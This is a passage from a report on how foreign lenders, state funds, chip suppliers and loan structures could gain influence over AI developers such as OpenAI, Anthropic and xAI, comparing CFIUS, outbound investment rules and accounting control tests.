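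- **MGX**, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion fundraising in October 2024. It was also one of the first equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.
- **The Qatar Investment Authority** bought shares in xAI in 2024 and in Anthropic in 2025.
- **Humain**, a Saudi state-owned AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. Its stake became SpaceX shares after the takeover.

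Press reports described the OpenAI fundraising as a sale of convertible notes. The notes would convert into shares only if OpenAI became a for-profit company within two years, a decision MGX did not control. CFIUS would therefore have had little reason to count MGX's future stake when MGX bought the notes. OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, so the notes have presumably become shares.

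The companies named these investors in their announcements but did not set out their voting rights, information rights or vetoes. A shareholder with a small stake and no special rights has little power, but might learn a great deal if it also had an observer on the board. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the size of an investment how much power or information the investor has.

#### Money in exchange for chips

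The best evidence that Gulf money has bought something strategic comes from a deal between governments. On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved Emirati companies buy AI chips without a separate licence for each purchase. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) points out that the department linked this decision to Emirati promises to invest in American AI infrastructure. An earlier agreement had paired a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with Emirati money for Stargate sites in the United States.

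The Emirates therefore got easier access to chips at least partly because it had money to invest. It bargained openly with the American government, which had its own reasons to agree. This shows that a state investor may want something besides a financial return, and that an official who examined only the contracts between MGX and OpenAI would miss part of the bargain. It doesn't show that MGX used its rights as an investor to change what OpenAI does.

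Yu argues that this mixture of motives distinguishes state funds from private ones. A private fund must return its investors' money on a schedule, but a state fund can use one deal to seek profits, a domestic industry and a diplomatic relationship, and it can wait much longer for all of them.

### How SoftBank paid for its OpenAI shares

The Japanese investment group SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI. In February 2026, when its stake was 11%, IFR, a publication on capital markets, ranked it the third-largest investor after OpenAI's non-profit foundation and Microsoft. SoftBank agreed that month to invest another $30 billion, in three payments of $10 billion. It made the last payment in October, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

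SoftBank first funded these payments with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term money. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the Japanese banks Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG agreed in March to lend up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) reports that more than 30 institutions eventually took part.

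SoftBank no longer has the bridge loan. It had drawn $30 billion and still owed $25.9 billion when it decided to repay the rest on 15 September, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). It cancelled the unused $10 billion two weeks later, and it funded its final payment to OpenAI with foreign bonds.

That loan gave the lenders some indirect power over OpenAI's funding until September, when SoftBank repaid it and cancelled the unused part. If the lenders had refused to release the money, SoftBank would have had to find it elsewhere or miss a payment it had promised.

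#### Is any loan secured on OpenAI shares?

SoftBank probably has no loan secured on its OpenAI shares, but published accounts disagree about whether the $10 billion loan it arranged in August 2026 is secured on them.

SoftBank first sought the $10 billion loan in April, secured on its OpenAI stake at an interest rate of about 7.88%, according to The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan*. The banks would have had no claim on SoftBank beyond the shares, and they objected because shares in a private company are hard to value and sell. CNA's *Exclusive-SoftBank renews talks for $10 billion loan against OpenAI stake, adds concessions* reports that SoftBank reopened the talks by offering to guarantee repayment itself. At that stage, in July, the plan still included a pledge of the shares.

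The final loan runs for two years. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and the American investment firm Apollo arranged it, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*. If the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls sharply, the borrower may have to post cash or repay early.

Mint's headline describes the loan as "backed by" the stake, and The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026) describes the stake as collateral. SoftBank's own slides use the vaguer phrase "financing agreement using OpenAI shares". Observer reported in November that the loan refers to the value of the shares, but that the collateral is cash and the OpenAI shares "remain unpledged".

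Observer's account is the most convincing because it is the latest and contrasts this loan with another for which SoftBank did pledge shares. It also fits the banks' earlier objections, since cash is much safer collateral than shares in a private company. The terms may have changed between July and August, or the earlier reports may have used "backed by" loosely.

| SoftBank loan | Size | Security | Status |
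| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge loan for OpenAI | $40bn, of which $30bn drawn | None | Repaid in September 2026 |
| Loan tied to the value of OpenAI's shares | $10bn | Cash and SoftBank's guarantee | Two-year term from August 2026 |
| Loan secured on shares in the chip designer Arm | up to $25bn | Arm shares | Due in September 2028 |

#### If SoftBank defaulted

According to Observer, a default on the $10 billion loan would not give the lenders any OpenAI shares. They would take the cash collateral and then claim the rest from SoftBank under its guarantee. SoftBank might sell some OpenAI shares to pay them, and CFIUS would then look at the buyer as in any other share sale.

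If SoftBank had pledged the shares instead, the lenders could have covered a $10 billion debt by taking about 1.2% of OpenAI. After the October payment, SoftBank's stake was worth about $110 billion at the valuation it used in September, which puts the whole company at roughly $840 billion. If OpenAI lost half its value, the lenders would need 2.4%, split among them, to cover the same debt.

A stake that small would not give a lender control. Under the American rule on foreign loans, CFIUS could act only if the lender was also about to gain a board seat, access to technical information or involvement in sensitive decisions, and only if OpenAI counted as a sensitive business. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Apollo are American, so any shares they took from SoftBank would reduce foreign ownership of OpenAI. Officials should worry instead about the lenders later selling those shares, because they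 would want the best price and a foreign buyer might offer it.

The British, European and Japanese rules would add little. A 2.4% stake is far below the United Kingdom's thresholds for mandatory approval. Japan screens some foreign loans to Japanese companies, but it exempts banks. Even the full $40 billion bridge loan came to about 15% of SoftBank's consolidated liabilities, well short of the half that the Japanese test requires.

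SoftBank does not look close to default. It reported $32 billion of cash, investments and unused borrowing capacity at the end of September, more than three times the size of this loan. But its own measure of debt leaves out some loans secured on shares, which the credit-rating company S&P includes. S&P put SoftBank's debt at 33% of the value of its assets in March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*, whereas SoftBank's slides give 17%.

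A fall in OpenAI's value could also reduce the value of SoftBank's largest investments and force it to find cash for the lenders. SoftBank's share price fell 14.5% on 20 November as technology stocks dropped across Asia, then recovered 4.7% on the next trading day.

#### What SoftBank's lenders could influence

A lender to SoftBank has no contract with OpenAI and no right to its secrets, so it could influence OpenAI's decisions only through SoftBank. For example, the lenders would benefit if OpenAI listed its shares, because listed shares are easier to value and sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June, though The Star reports that it may wait until next year. If SoftBank needed a waiver from its lenders, they could ask it to press for an earlier listing. Nobody has reported such a request, and SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI might not be enough to secure one.

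The banks used their bargaining power over SoftBank to refuse a loan secured only on OpenAI shares and get a guarantee. This was ordinary caution about repayment, and it made the banks less likely to end up with the shares.

Denial is more plausible, because SoftBank is also becoming one of OpenAI's main landlords. On 17 August, 17 subsidiaries of its energy business, SB Energy, signed leases with a company affiliated with OpenAI. The leases cover about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity, each for an initial term of 20 years. If SoftBank's lenders forced it to save money, it might delay construction. OpenAI could then lose capacity it was counting on, even if the lenders never took any OpenAI shares.

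In the quarter to September, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge, partly for deposits it could not recover, after it revised its plans to buy power equipment. Observer does not attribute the revision to lenders, but the revision shows that a shareholder's spending decisions can affect the physical projects a developer depends on.

### Loans secured on chips and data centres

Many AI data centres belong to special purpose vehicles, which borrow to build or equip them and rent them to a developer. The $63 billion of chip financing for Anthropic works this way. xAI planned a similar deal, according to press reports in October 2025. A vehicle would raise about $20 billion, including up to $12.5 billion in debt, to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for its second large data centre in Memphis.

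American firms led both deals. But the banks that arrange a loan often sell much of it to others, so their names don't reveal who will hold the debt a year later.

A lender to such a vehicle typically takes security over nearly everything the vehicle owns:

| What the lender could take | What it could do next | Effect on the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chips | Sell them or rent them to someone else | Loses computing capacity |
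| The right to the rent | Collect the developer's payments directly | Little change while it keeps paying |
| The shares in the vehicle | Become the developer's landlord | May struggle to renew or expand the lease |
| The building and its power contracts | Appoint a new operator | Possible interruptions, and new staff near the servers |

The developer has some protection, because a tenant often gets the lender to promise that the tenant can keep using the equipment as long as it pays the rent, even if the vehicle defaults. Without that promise, a developer that paid its rent on time could still lose its chips if the vehicle defaulted.

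The vehicle can get into financial trouble even when its tenant is financially healthy. Buildings and electrical equipment may last for decades, but chips become outdated much sooner. Yu warns that if the tenant's contract ends before the debt is due, the lenders bear the risk that the vehicle can't find a new tenant or refinance the loan.

#### The cost of taking the chips

The invented Cayman Islands company described earlier borrowed $2 billion to buy chips, with three Chinese state banks holding 54% of the loan. In this example, after two years the company still owes $1.4 billion and breaches a covenant. The chips would now sell for $1.25 billion. The American developer that uses them is due to pay $1.8 billion in rent over the next three years.

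A commercial lender would keep the developer as a tenant, because the rent covers the debt and leaves $400 million for interest and running costs. If the lenders sold the chips instead, they would fall $150 million short. The Chinese banks would bear 54% of that loss, or $81 million, and would also give up future interest.

No bank that cared only about profit would do this, but a state that wanted to delay a rival's model might consider $81 million a low price. The three banks have enough votes to enforce the loan without the others. The plan would work only if the vehicle had defaulted, the developer had no promise that it could keep the chips, and no replacements were available. The banks also couldn't legally ship advanced chips from the United States to China without a licence.

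CFIUS might be able to stop foreign lenders from taking over a working data centre, but it would have a weaker claim to jurisdiction over the chips alone. The United Kingdom can review acquisitions of sensitive assets as well as companies, which might help if the data centre were there.

#### Why the lender wouldn't get the model

A lender that seizes chips doesn't acquire the model that was running on them. The weights belong to the developer, and a security interest in a machine doesn't include the data on it. An AI chip's working memory also loses its contents when the power is switched off. Copies on storage drives last longer, but the developer can encrypt them and delete them before it leaves the data centre.

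The risk is greater if the lender takes over the site while the developer is still using it, because a new operator's technicians might tamper with equipment or try to copy data. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping control of security and reserving the right to approve any new operator. Officials reviewing a chip loan should therefore check who can replace the operator.

Chip lenders' main power over a developer is to deny it the chips, and they have little influence over its research. They might require the developer to keep the chips in one place or insure them, but they would rarely have a reason to care which model it trains.

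#### Gulf ownership of data centres

State funds can also buy data centres outright. MGX closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion of commitments. Weeks later it joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners in buying Aligned Data Centers, valued at about $40 billion.

MGX therefore has interests in a developer, in that developer's data-centre project and in a separate data-centre company. A screening authority that reviewed each interest separately might find only minority stakes. To judge MGX's overall position, the authority would need to know whether the developers MGX has invested in also rent from the companies it partly owns.

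Owning part of a data centre does not determine who controls the computing inside it. Yu recommends asking who can use the capacity, who sets the prices and what happens when the parties disagree. The answers are in the financing and operating agreements, which are rarely public.

### The loan linked to ByteDance

In November 2026 banks stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would have used. The banks were still deciding whether to join the loan, according to the original Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times as *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. Some accounts call the loan frozen, which wrongly suggests that the borrower already had the money.

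The Singaporean bank DBS was arranging a loan for Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that rents out computing capacity. Aolani planned to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia that ByteDance would use remotely. On 16 November the United States announced that data-centre operators in several countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would need a licence to buy advanced AI chips. Bankers at five lenders then discussed pulling out or staying out because they feared the loan might break the new rule. Some privately described the loan as dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners to comply.

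Other loans ran into similar trouble, as NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports:

- Some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance and other customers.
- One bank declined to join a $372 million loan to Digital Halo for a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba.
- At least one fund stayed out of a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use.

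Lenders can quickly deny a company computing capacity. They began to reassess their deals the day after the announcement, whereas a full CFIUS review takes months. But the banks acted because they were afraid of breaking American law, not to pursue aims of their own, and the companies that stood to lose were Chinese. The case is good evidence of how much data centres depend on lenders, but it does little to show that a foreign lender would cut off an American developer.

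Data centres that already rent a lot of computing capacity to Chinese companies need a licence to continue, and have 90 days to get it. A data centre that loses its main customer may be unable to repay its loans, so lenders could take over some of these sites. By late November Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's largest banks were reviewing their data-centre clients.

Some banks also want to reduce their potential losses on these loans. They can sell a loan, which changes the lender, or use a "significant risk transfer", in which investors agree to cover part of the losses for a fee. Singapore's United Overseas Bank is seeking such a deal, worth about $1 billion, which includes data-centre loans. The bank usually remains the lender on record, so an official with a list of lenders would not see the investors who share the losses. These investors normally have no vote on the loan,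 though their contract with the bank may limit how the bank deals with the borrower.

### Nvidia's financing of its customers

Chip suppliers finance AI companies too. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invests in companies that buy its products, lends to them or guarantees their debts. Open Magazine's *Nvidia's AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny Over Financial Stability* explains the main criticism, which is that purchases financed this way can make demand for AI look stronger than it is. These deals are not necessarily improper.

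The scrutiny in that headline was still a prediction when the article appeared on 25 November. It came from executives in Taiwan's chip industry, who told the country's Central News Agency that they expected new American rules or a formal oversight system. One thought Washington might make Nvidia disclose more about its financing agreements. The article names no American agency that has opened an inquiry. The executives' concern is also financial stability, so any new rules might reveal how much Nvidia's customers owe but not what Nvidia can make them do.

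Recent events suggest that those customers may depend heavily on Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November. A Taiwanese executive said his return had eased worries about Nvidia's promises to fund cloud companies and AI software developers. If one person's departure can put those promises in doubt, at least some customers may have little protection in their contracts.

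A supplier that also lends can deny a customer computing capacity in more ways than a bank can. It can refuse a waiver on the loan and delay the next delivery of chips at the same time. It may also know when the customer needs more chips, and therefore when to ask for a concession. The article gives no example of Nvidia using its financing to direct a customer's research or cut off its supply.

Because Nvidia is American, CFIUS has no role in its loans to American companies. Even if a foreign chip maker made the same loans, CFIUS would normally treat them as ordinary debt until a default was near. Japan's test could cover such loans to a Japanese company, but only if the company owed the chip maker more than half of its total liabilities.

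## Two existing tests that look past share ownership

An authority that wanted to judge lenders by their power over a borrower could build on two existing tests. The US Treasury Department has a rule for deciding when a loan is close enough to a share purchase to be treated as one, and applies it to American money going into Chinese technology companies. Accountants have a test for identifying who controls a company without owning it, which they use to decide whose accounts should include that company's results.

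### American loans to Chinese AI companies

While CFIUS screens foreign investment in the United States, the Outbound Investment Security Program has, since 2 January 2025, restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or some kinds of AI. American citizens, residents and companies may not make certain investments in these companies and must notify the Treasury Department of certain others. For AI, which rule applies currently depends on what a system is for and how much computing power was used to train it.

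US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, notifiable or neither. Officials do not review these deals case by case. If an investor skips reasonable inquiries, Treasury may treat it as knowing what those inquiries would have revealed.

The department received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In October 2026 it announced its first penalty, a $200,000 fine for Amidi, the parent of a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had put just over $90,000 into a Shanghai robotics and AI company, and Amidi's side never notified the department. Officials found the deal through their own monitoring, according to National Law Review's *Revised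 Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

#### Which debts count

Cooley's *Assessing the Impact of the Outbound Investment Security Program on Debt Transactions* sets out how the rule sorts debt. A note that can convert into shares is a contingent equity interest under 31 CFR 850.205, so buying one is a covered transaction, even if conversion is years away. Under section 850.210, other debt counts if it gives the American lender any of the following:

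- an interest in the borrower's profits
- a right to appoint members of its board
- comparable financial or governance rights that are characteristic of an equity investment but not typical of a loan

A warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, counts even if the lender receives it as a small extra with an ordinary loan. Convertible notes from a publicly traded company are exempt. Cooley warns that a loan repaid from royalties or a share of revenue might count as an interest in profits, even though a company can have revenue without making a profit. An American lender that took 2% of a Chinese chatbot's sales instead of interest would therefore run a legal risk.

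An American lender can accept voting shares in a Chinese AI company as security without making a covered transaction. Foreclosing and taking ownership of the shares is a covered transaction, unless the pledge predates the programme. Suppose an American fund lends $200 million to a Chinese developer and takes a pledge over 30% of its shares. If the developer's work falls into the banned category, the fund generally can't take the shares after a default. It would probably have to find another buyer for them or accept something else. That makes the pledge less valuable to the fund and weakens its position in any waiver talks.

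#### The proposal of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the department proposed new regulations under the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which Congress had passed the previous December. Comments are due by 7 December 2026. The department must issue the final regulations by 13 March 2027, and the current ones apply until the new ones take effect, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

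The proposal's largest change for AI is to which borrowers are prohibited. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), it would ban investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", its new name for an AI system. The thresholds based on purpose and computing power would disappear. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) adds that the ban would extend to many companies that build software on top of someone else's model. A convertible loan that an American fund can make today if it notifies the Treasury could therefore become illegal.

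The treatment of debt would change less. National Law Review reports that the proposal still covers equity-like debt and lists bank lending among the new exceptions. Milbank's *U.S. Treasury Department Proposes To Expand Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) says the proposal keeps existing exceptions for traditional debt. These accounts may describe the same thing, since the current definition already excludes conventional loans and the proposal may only make that explicit. The exact wording matters most to private credit funds, because they are not banks.

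Converting a note into shares can be a covered transaction in its own right, but the proposal would add a requirement that the investor know the relevant facts. The new conversion provision would not apply to notes that investors bought before the regulations took effect. Suppose an American fund buys a convertible note from a Chinese developer in December 2026 and only has to notify the department. It could apparently convert the note in 2028, even though the new rules would ban it from buying the same shares directly. Investors therefore have a reason to buy such notes before the regulations take effect.

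Before the proposal appeared, it was also unclear whether a loan's purpose would matter. Freshfields (2026) pointed out in April that the Act could be read to cover an investment only if the money funded a sensitive technology. That would have been a serious weakness, because a company that borrows to build an office can spend the cash it saves on chips. As A&O Shearman describes the proposal, the ban depends on what the company does, so the borrower could not avoid it by earmarking the loan for something harmless.

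#### Power by contract

The proposal comes closest to a test for non-equity control in its definition of the companies it covers. The definition would include any entity that the government of China or another listed country, or certain other covered parties, can direct "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". A&O Shearman notes that the proposal sets no bright-line test. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects investors to need more costly inquiries as a result (*Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions*, 2026).

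The current rule already covers some companies of this kind. One of the department's examples is a company based outside China where a Chinese ministry has the power to direct management. The department therefore looks beyond share ownership when deciding whether a company is Chinese, but it does not use the same broad test when deciding whether an American lender has influence over that company.

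The new definition might apply to an American developer. If a Chinese state bank gained the contractual power to direct the developer's management, the developer could arguably become a covered company, and American investors would have to stop buying its unlisted shares or convertible notes. Ordinary covenants would probably not give the bank that much power, but if they did, the rule could cut the developer off from its American investors and leave it more dependent on the bank.

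#### Similar words, different answers

The American rules for inbound and outbound loans describe equity-like debt in almost the same words, but they treat convertible notes differently. In this comparison, the Chinese borrower works in one of the restricted fields:

| Financing | American lender, Chinese AI company | Foreign lender, American AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loan | Not covered | CFIUS normally waits until a default or similar event could give the lender control or certain other rights |
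| Loan with a share of profits and a board seat | Covered | Covered if it gives control, or if the borrower is a sensitive business |
| Convertible note with no other rights | Covered at purchase, unless the company is publicly traded | CFIUS considers how soon the note may convert, who controls conversion and whether the stake is known |
| Pledged shares, taken after a default | Covered | Covered if the shares give control, or a stake in a sensitive business with certain rights; some syndicate lenders are exempt |

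The difference fits each rule's purpose. The 2023 order behind the outbound programme was aimed at American investment that helps Chinese companies succeed, including through the "intangible benefits" that often come with the money. An investor has a reason to help the company as soon as it buys a note. CFIUS is concerned with what a foreign investor can do to an American company, and a noteholder without other rights can do little before conversion.

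The outbound approach is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on the size of the eventual stake, which nobody could calculate at signing for the $2 billion note in the earlier example. If CFIUS used the same approach, it could examine the investor before the developer got into trouble, but it would also have to examine many notes that never give anyone influence.

#### What a list of rights misses

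The outbound rule depends on the rights a contract gives the lender, so the lender and borrower can usually tell before they sign whether a loan counts. They don't have to predict how the lender will behave.

But a lender can have great power without any of the listed rights. Suppose an American lender held 60% of a loan to a Chinese developer, as in the cash-floor example. If the loan had typical covenants, the outbound rule would not cover it, however much the lender could demand after a breach.

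Typical loan terms can also change. If lenders to AI developers began to insist on sending an observer to board meetings, lawyers could eventually argue that this was a normal feature of such loans. The right would then be less likely to count, even if it gave lenders as much influence as before.

The rule also misses most supply contracts. The department's FAQ excludes technology licensing, consulting and procurement contracts from the programme unless the parties use them to evade it. A cloud company that bought a developer's convertible note and supplied all the developer's computing would have to consider the note, but not the computing contract, which might give it more power.

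### How Chinese companies are controlled by contract

China limits foreign ownership in several industries, including many internet services. Since about 2000, Chinese internet companies have worked around these limits by listing a holding company abroad, often one registered in the Cayman Islands. The holding company does not own the Chinese company that has the restricted licences. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own that company on paper and are known as its nominee owners.

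A subsidiary of the holding company then signs a set of contracts with the nominee owners and the licensed company:

| Contract | What it usually does |
| --- | --- |
| Loan | The subsidiary lends the nominee owners money to put into the licensed company, often without interest. They may be able to repay it only by giving up their shares. |
| Share pledge | The nominee owners pledge their shares to the subsidiary, which has a claim on them if anyone breaks the contracts. |
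| Purchase option | The subsidiary, or someone it chooses, can buy the shares at a very low price when Chinese law allows. |
| Voting proxy | The nominee owners let the subsidiary use their votes. |
| Service agreement | The licensed company pays the subsidiary for technology and other services, which can move most of its profit to the foreign-listed group. |

Suppose the licensed company earns ¥1 billion before paying for these services, and the subsidiary charges it ¥950 million. The nominee owners hold all the shares, but 95% of the profit goes to the foreign-listed group. The nominee owners can't replace the directors to stop the payments, because they have signed away their votes.

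None of these contracts alone would give the subsidiary the same position. The loan might look like a modest sum lent to two private individuals, and the service agreement like an ordinary technology contract. An official who reviewed them one at a time could miss the control they create together.

The arrangement also depends on the nominee owners keeping their promises, because whoever holds the shares may be able to take the business back despite the contracts. In May 2011 Yahoo, then a large shareholder in the Chinese internet company Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, had moved to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said that Alipay needed Chinese ownership to get a licence, and the contracts that had let Alibaba control the business ended. Yahoo and SoftBank, another large shareholder, had to negotiate compensation.

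### Who directs the company and who bears the losses?

Accountants have to decide how to treat such companies because a parent company adds the revenue, assets and debts of the businesses it controls to its own accounts, which is called consolidation. A parent usually controls a business through a majority of the votes, but a test based on votes alone is easy to get around. The American energy company Enron used special purpose vehicles to keep large debts out of its accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

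American standard-setters responded in 2003 with a separate test for "variable interest entities", now part of Topic 810 of the US accounting code (ASC 810). Broadly, a company falls into this category if its shareholders have put in too little money for it to finance itself, lack power over its main decisions, are protected from its losses, or have no right to its gains.

One party must consolidate such a company if it has both of the following:

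- **Power:** it can direct the activities that most significantly affect the company's economic performance.
- **A financial stake:** it must absorb losses, or has a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the company.

The party that meets both conditions is called the primary beneficiary. As under the CFIUS definition of control, power counts even if nobody uses it.

Both conditions matter for companies that buy chips and rent them to AI developers. Broadcom's promise to cover part of the lenders' losses in the Anthropic chip financing could give it a significant financial stake in the vehicle that owns the chips. To decide whether Broadcom should consolidate the vehicle, accountants would also need to know who can sell the chips or rent them to another customer.

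They may also have to consider what would happen after a default. In one ASC 810 example, a vehicle owns commercial mortgages. One company collects the routine payments, and another manages loans that have defaulted. The second company can have power over the vehicle because its decisions affect the vehicle's performance most, even though the first does more of the daily work.

#### The international standard

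IFRS 10, the standard used in the European Union and many other places, uses similar ideas. An investor controls a company if it has power over the company, exposure to variable returns from it, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. IFRS 10 applies this test to every company and has no separate category for variable interest entities. Its guidance on convertible notes, dependence and lenders' rights is particularly useful here.

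A right to convert debt into shares can give an investor power over a company before the investor uses it, if the investor is practically able to use it. In one example, three investors each hold a third of the votes. One of them also holds debt that it can convert at any time, and converting would raise its share to 60% and benefit it commercially. That investor already has power over the company. American accountants generally give less weight to votes that an investor doesn't have yet.

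IFRS 10 also treats some kinds of dependence as signs that an investor may have power over a company, such as when the company relies on the investor for much of its funding or for critical technology, services or supplies. But if the investor has no other rights, economic dependence does not give it power. A chip maker would not control a developer merely because the developer could not operate without its chips.

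Lenders usually don't count as controlling a borrower because both standards distinguish the power to run a company from "protective rights", which only protect the holder's interests and don't give control on their own. IFRS 10 gives examples that could appear in a loan contract, including limits on activities that would make the borrower much riskier, a right to approve unusually large capital spending, and a right to seize assets after a default.

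Accountants would therefore be unlikely to decide that the 60% lender in the cash-floor example controlled the developer when it made the loan. They could decide that it had control after the breach if the waiver let it set the budget, choose the chief executive and approve every computing contract, because these rights would go well beyond protecting repayment. But if the lender only advised the managers to cut research and they did so to keep it happy, it might still have no right that accountants would recognise as power.

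### Applying the test to Baidu

Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Ernie AI models, is a good example because its annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission describe its control contracts. Investors in New York buy an interest in a Cayman Islands company. Its consolidated businesses include Baidu Netcom, a licensed Chinese company in which Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has held almost all the shares as a nominee owner. The control contracts are mainly with Baidu Online, a Chinese subsidiary that the Cayman company does own.

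The contracts meet the power condition in several ways. The nominee owners let Baidu Online direct their votes and agree to appoint the directors it recommends. Baidu Online can also choose Baidu Netcom's senior managers. Baidu Netcom needs Baidu Online's consent to take on debt or sell assets in deals that would materially affect the business. A bank might ask for that last restriction too, but it would not usually control the votes and choose the managers.

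Baidu Online can also receive much of the benefit if Baidu Netcom does well and may have to pay if it does badly. It provides technology services to Baidu Netcom for fees, holds an option to buy its shares and has agreed to support it financially if necessary. Baidu concludes that its group is the primary beneficiary and consolidates Baidu Netcom without owning its shares.

A shareholder register would instead list Li as the main owner. But Li has also held more than half the votes in the Cayman company, through shares with extra voting rights, so the contracts transfer Baidu Netcom's profits to Baidu's investors without giving them much power over Li. An official who identified only the primary beneficiary would know which corporate group controlled Baidu Netcom, but would still have to find out who controlled the group.

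### Where the accounting test falls short

Baidu's accountants can read every contract and talk to the managers who use them, while outsiders get a summary only because Baidu sells securities to the public. Without the full contracts, an official could not reliably tell a protective right from real power, because a veto over "material" spending might apply to one computing deal a year or to all of them.

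A screening authority may also find the result hard to use, because a foreign lender that controlled an American developer would consolidate the developer in the lender's own accounts. A private fund or state bank may not publish detailed accounts, and it might follow different accounting rules. The American authority would then have to judge control itself or rely on accountants hired by the lender it was worried about.

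Accountants also look for a single controlling party. If several parties share power and must all agree on the main decisions, there may be no primary beneficiary. Influence short of control does not lead to consolidation either. Microsoft did not consolidate OpenAI, even though the British competition authority found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over the company. This is sensible for investors, because counting all of OpenAI's revenue as Microsoft's would mislead them, but influence short of control can still be a problem for a government.

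The requirement for a financial stake helps accountants identify who benefits from a business, but it could exclude an investor whose aims are political. Suppose a foreign state fund lends $10 million to a developer worth $50 billion and obtains a veto over its research projects. The fund's possible gains and losses are tiny compared with the developer's, so the fund would probably fail the financial half of the test even if the veto gave it real power.

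The accounting test may also miss activities that matter for national security. A developer's economic performance probably depends most on its computing contracts, prices and main models. Protecting the model weights or studying dangerous capabilities might have little effect on this year's profit. A foreign lender that controlled only those two activities could do serious harm without meeting the accounting definition of power.

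## What a test for control without shares would need

An accountant can overlook a lender with political aims, and each screening law leaves out some lenders. Applying every test to the same deals makes these gaps easier to see.

The five deals below are hypothetical. In each, an AI developer already owes $2 billion on loans from domestic lenders and $500 million in bills and leases. Its home country treats it as a sensitive company. In the United States, it qualifies as sensitive only because of its users' data. Officials know only that the financier is foreign.

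- **Credit line.** A bank provides 3% of a $4 billion unsecured credit line, or $120 million. Lenders decide on waivers by majority vote.
- **Budget-veto loan.** One lender provides $3 billion, which is 60% of the developer's borrowed money. This is the only secured loan, and the lender can veto the annual budget.
- **Convertible note.** An investor buys a $2 billion note with no votes, board seat or technical information. The note converts into voting shares when the developer next raises money.
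- **Share-backed loan.** A lender makes a loan to one of the developer's domestic shareholders, which pledges 26% of the developer's shares. The lender can vote or take the shares only after a default.
- **Chip lease.** A special purpose vehicle borrows from foreign lenders, buys chips and leases them to the developer. These chips provide 40% of the developer's computing. The lenders can repossess them if the vehicle defaults, even if the developer has paid its rent.

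The table gives the results as of the day the parties sign, assuming the developer is based in the country whose law applies. The outbound row applies the American rule on loans to Chinese companies as if it covered foreign money coming into the United States.

| Test | Credit line | Budget-veto loan | Convertible note | Share-backed loan | Chip lease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CFIUS** | Not caught | Depends on whether the veto is typical of a loan | Not caught until conversion is near | Not caught until a default is near | Not caught; after a default, depends on whether the lenders take a working business |
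| **Japan** | Not caught | Depends on whether the lender is exempt | Not caught | Depends on the shareholder's own debts | Depends on who lends to the vehicle |
| **Australia** | Not caught | Depends on whether the veto is an ordinary commercial term | Probably caught | Depends on which reading of the 2021 rules is right | Probably not caught |
| **United Kingdom** | Not caught | Caught if the government calls it in | Not caught until conversion | Not caught until the lender takes the shares | Depends on whether the lease gives influence over policy |
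| **European Union, from 2028** | Not caught | Probably caught | Not caught until conversion | Not caught until the lender takes the shares | Probably not caught |
| **Outbound rule** | Not caught | Depends on whether the veto is typical of a loan | Caught | Not caught until the lender takes the shares | Not caught |
| **Accounting test** | Not caught | Depends on whether the veto lets the lender run the business | Not caught | Not caught before a default | Not caught |

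### Why the results differ

The credit line passes every test, which is sensible if the bank acts alone, because a lender with 3% of the votes can't block a waiver or demand repayment. But seventeen banks owned by the same state, each with 3%, would together hold 51% of the votes. Japan's loan test would add their loans together if it didn't exempt banks.

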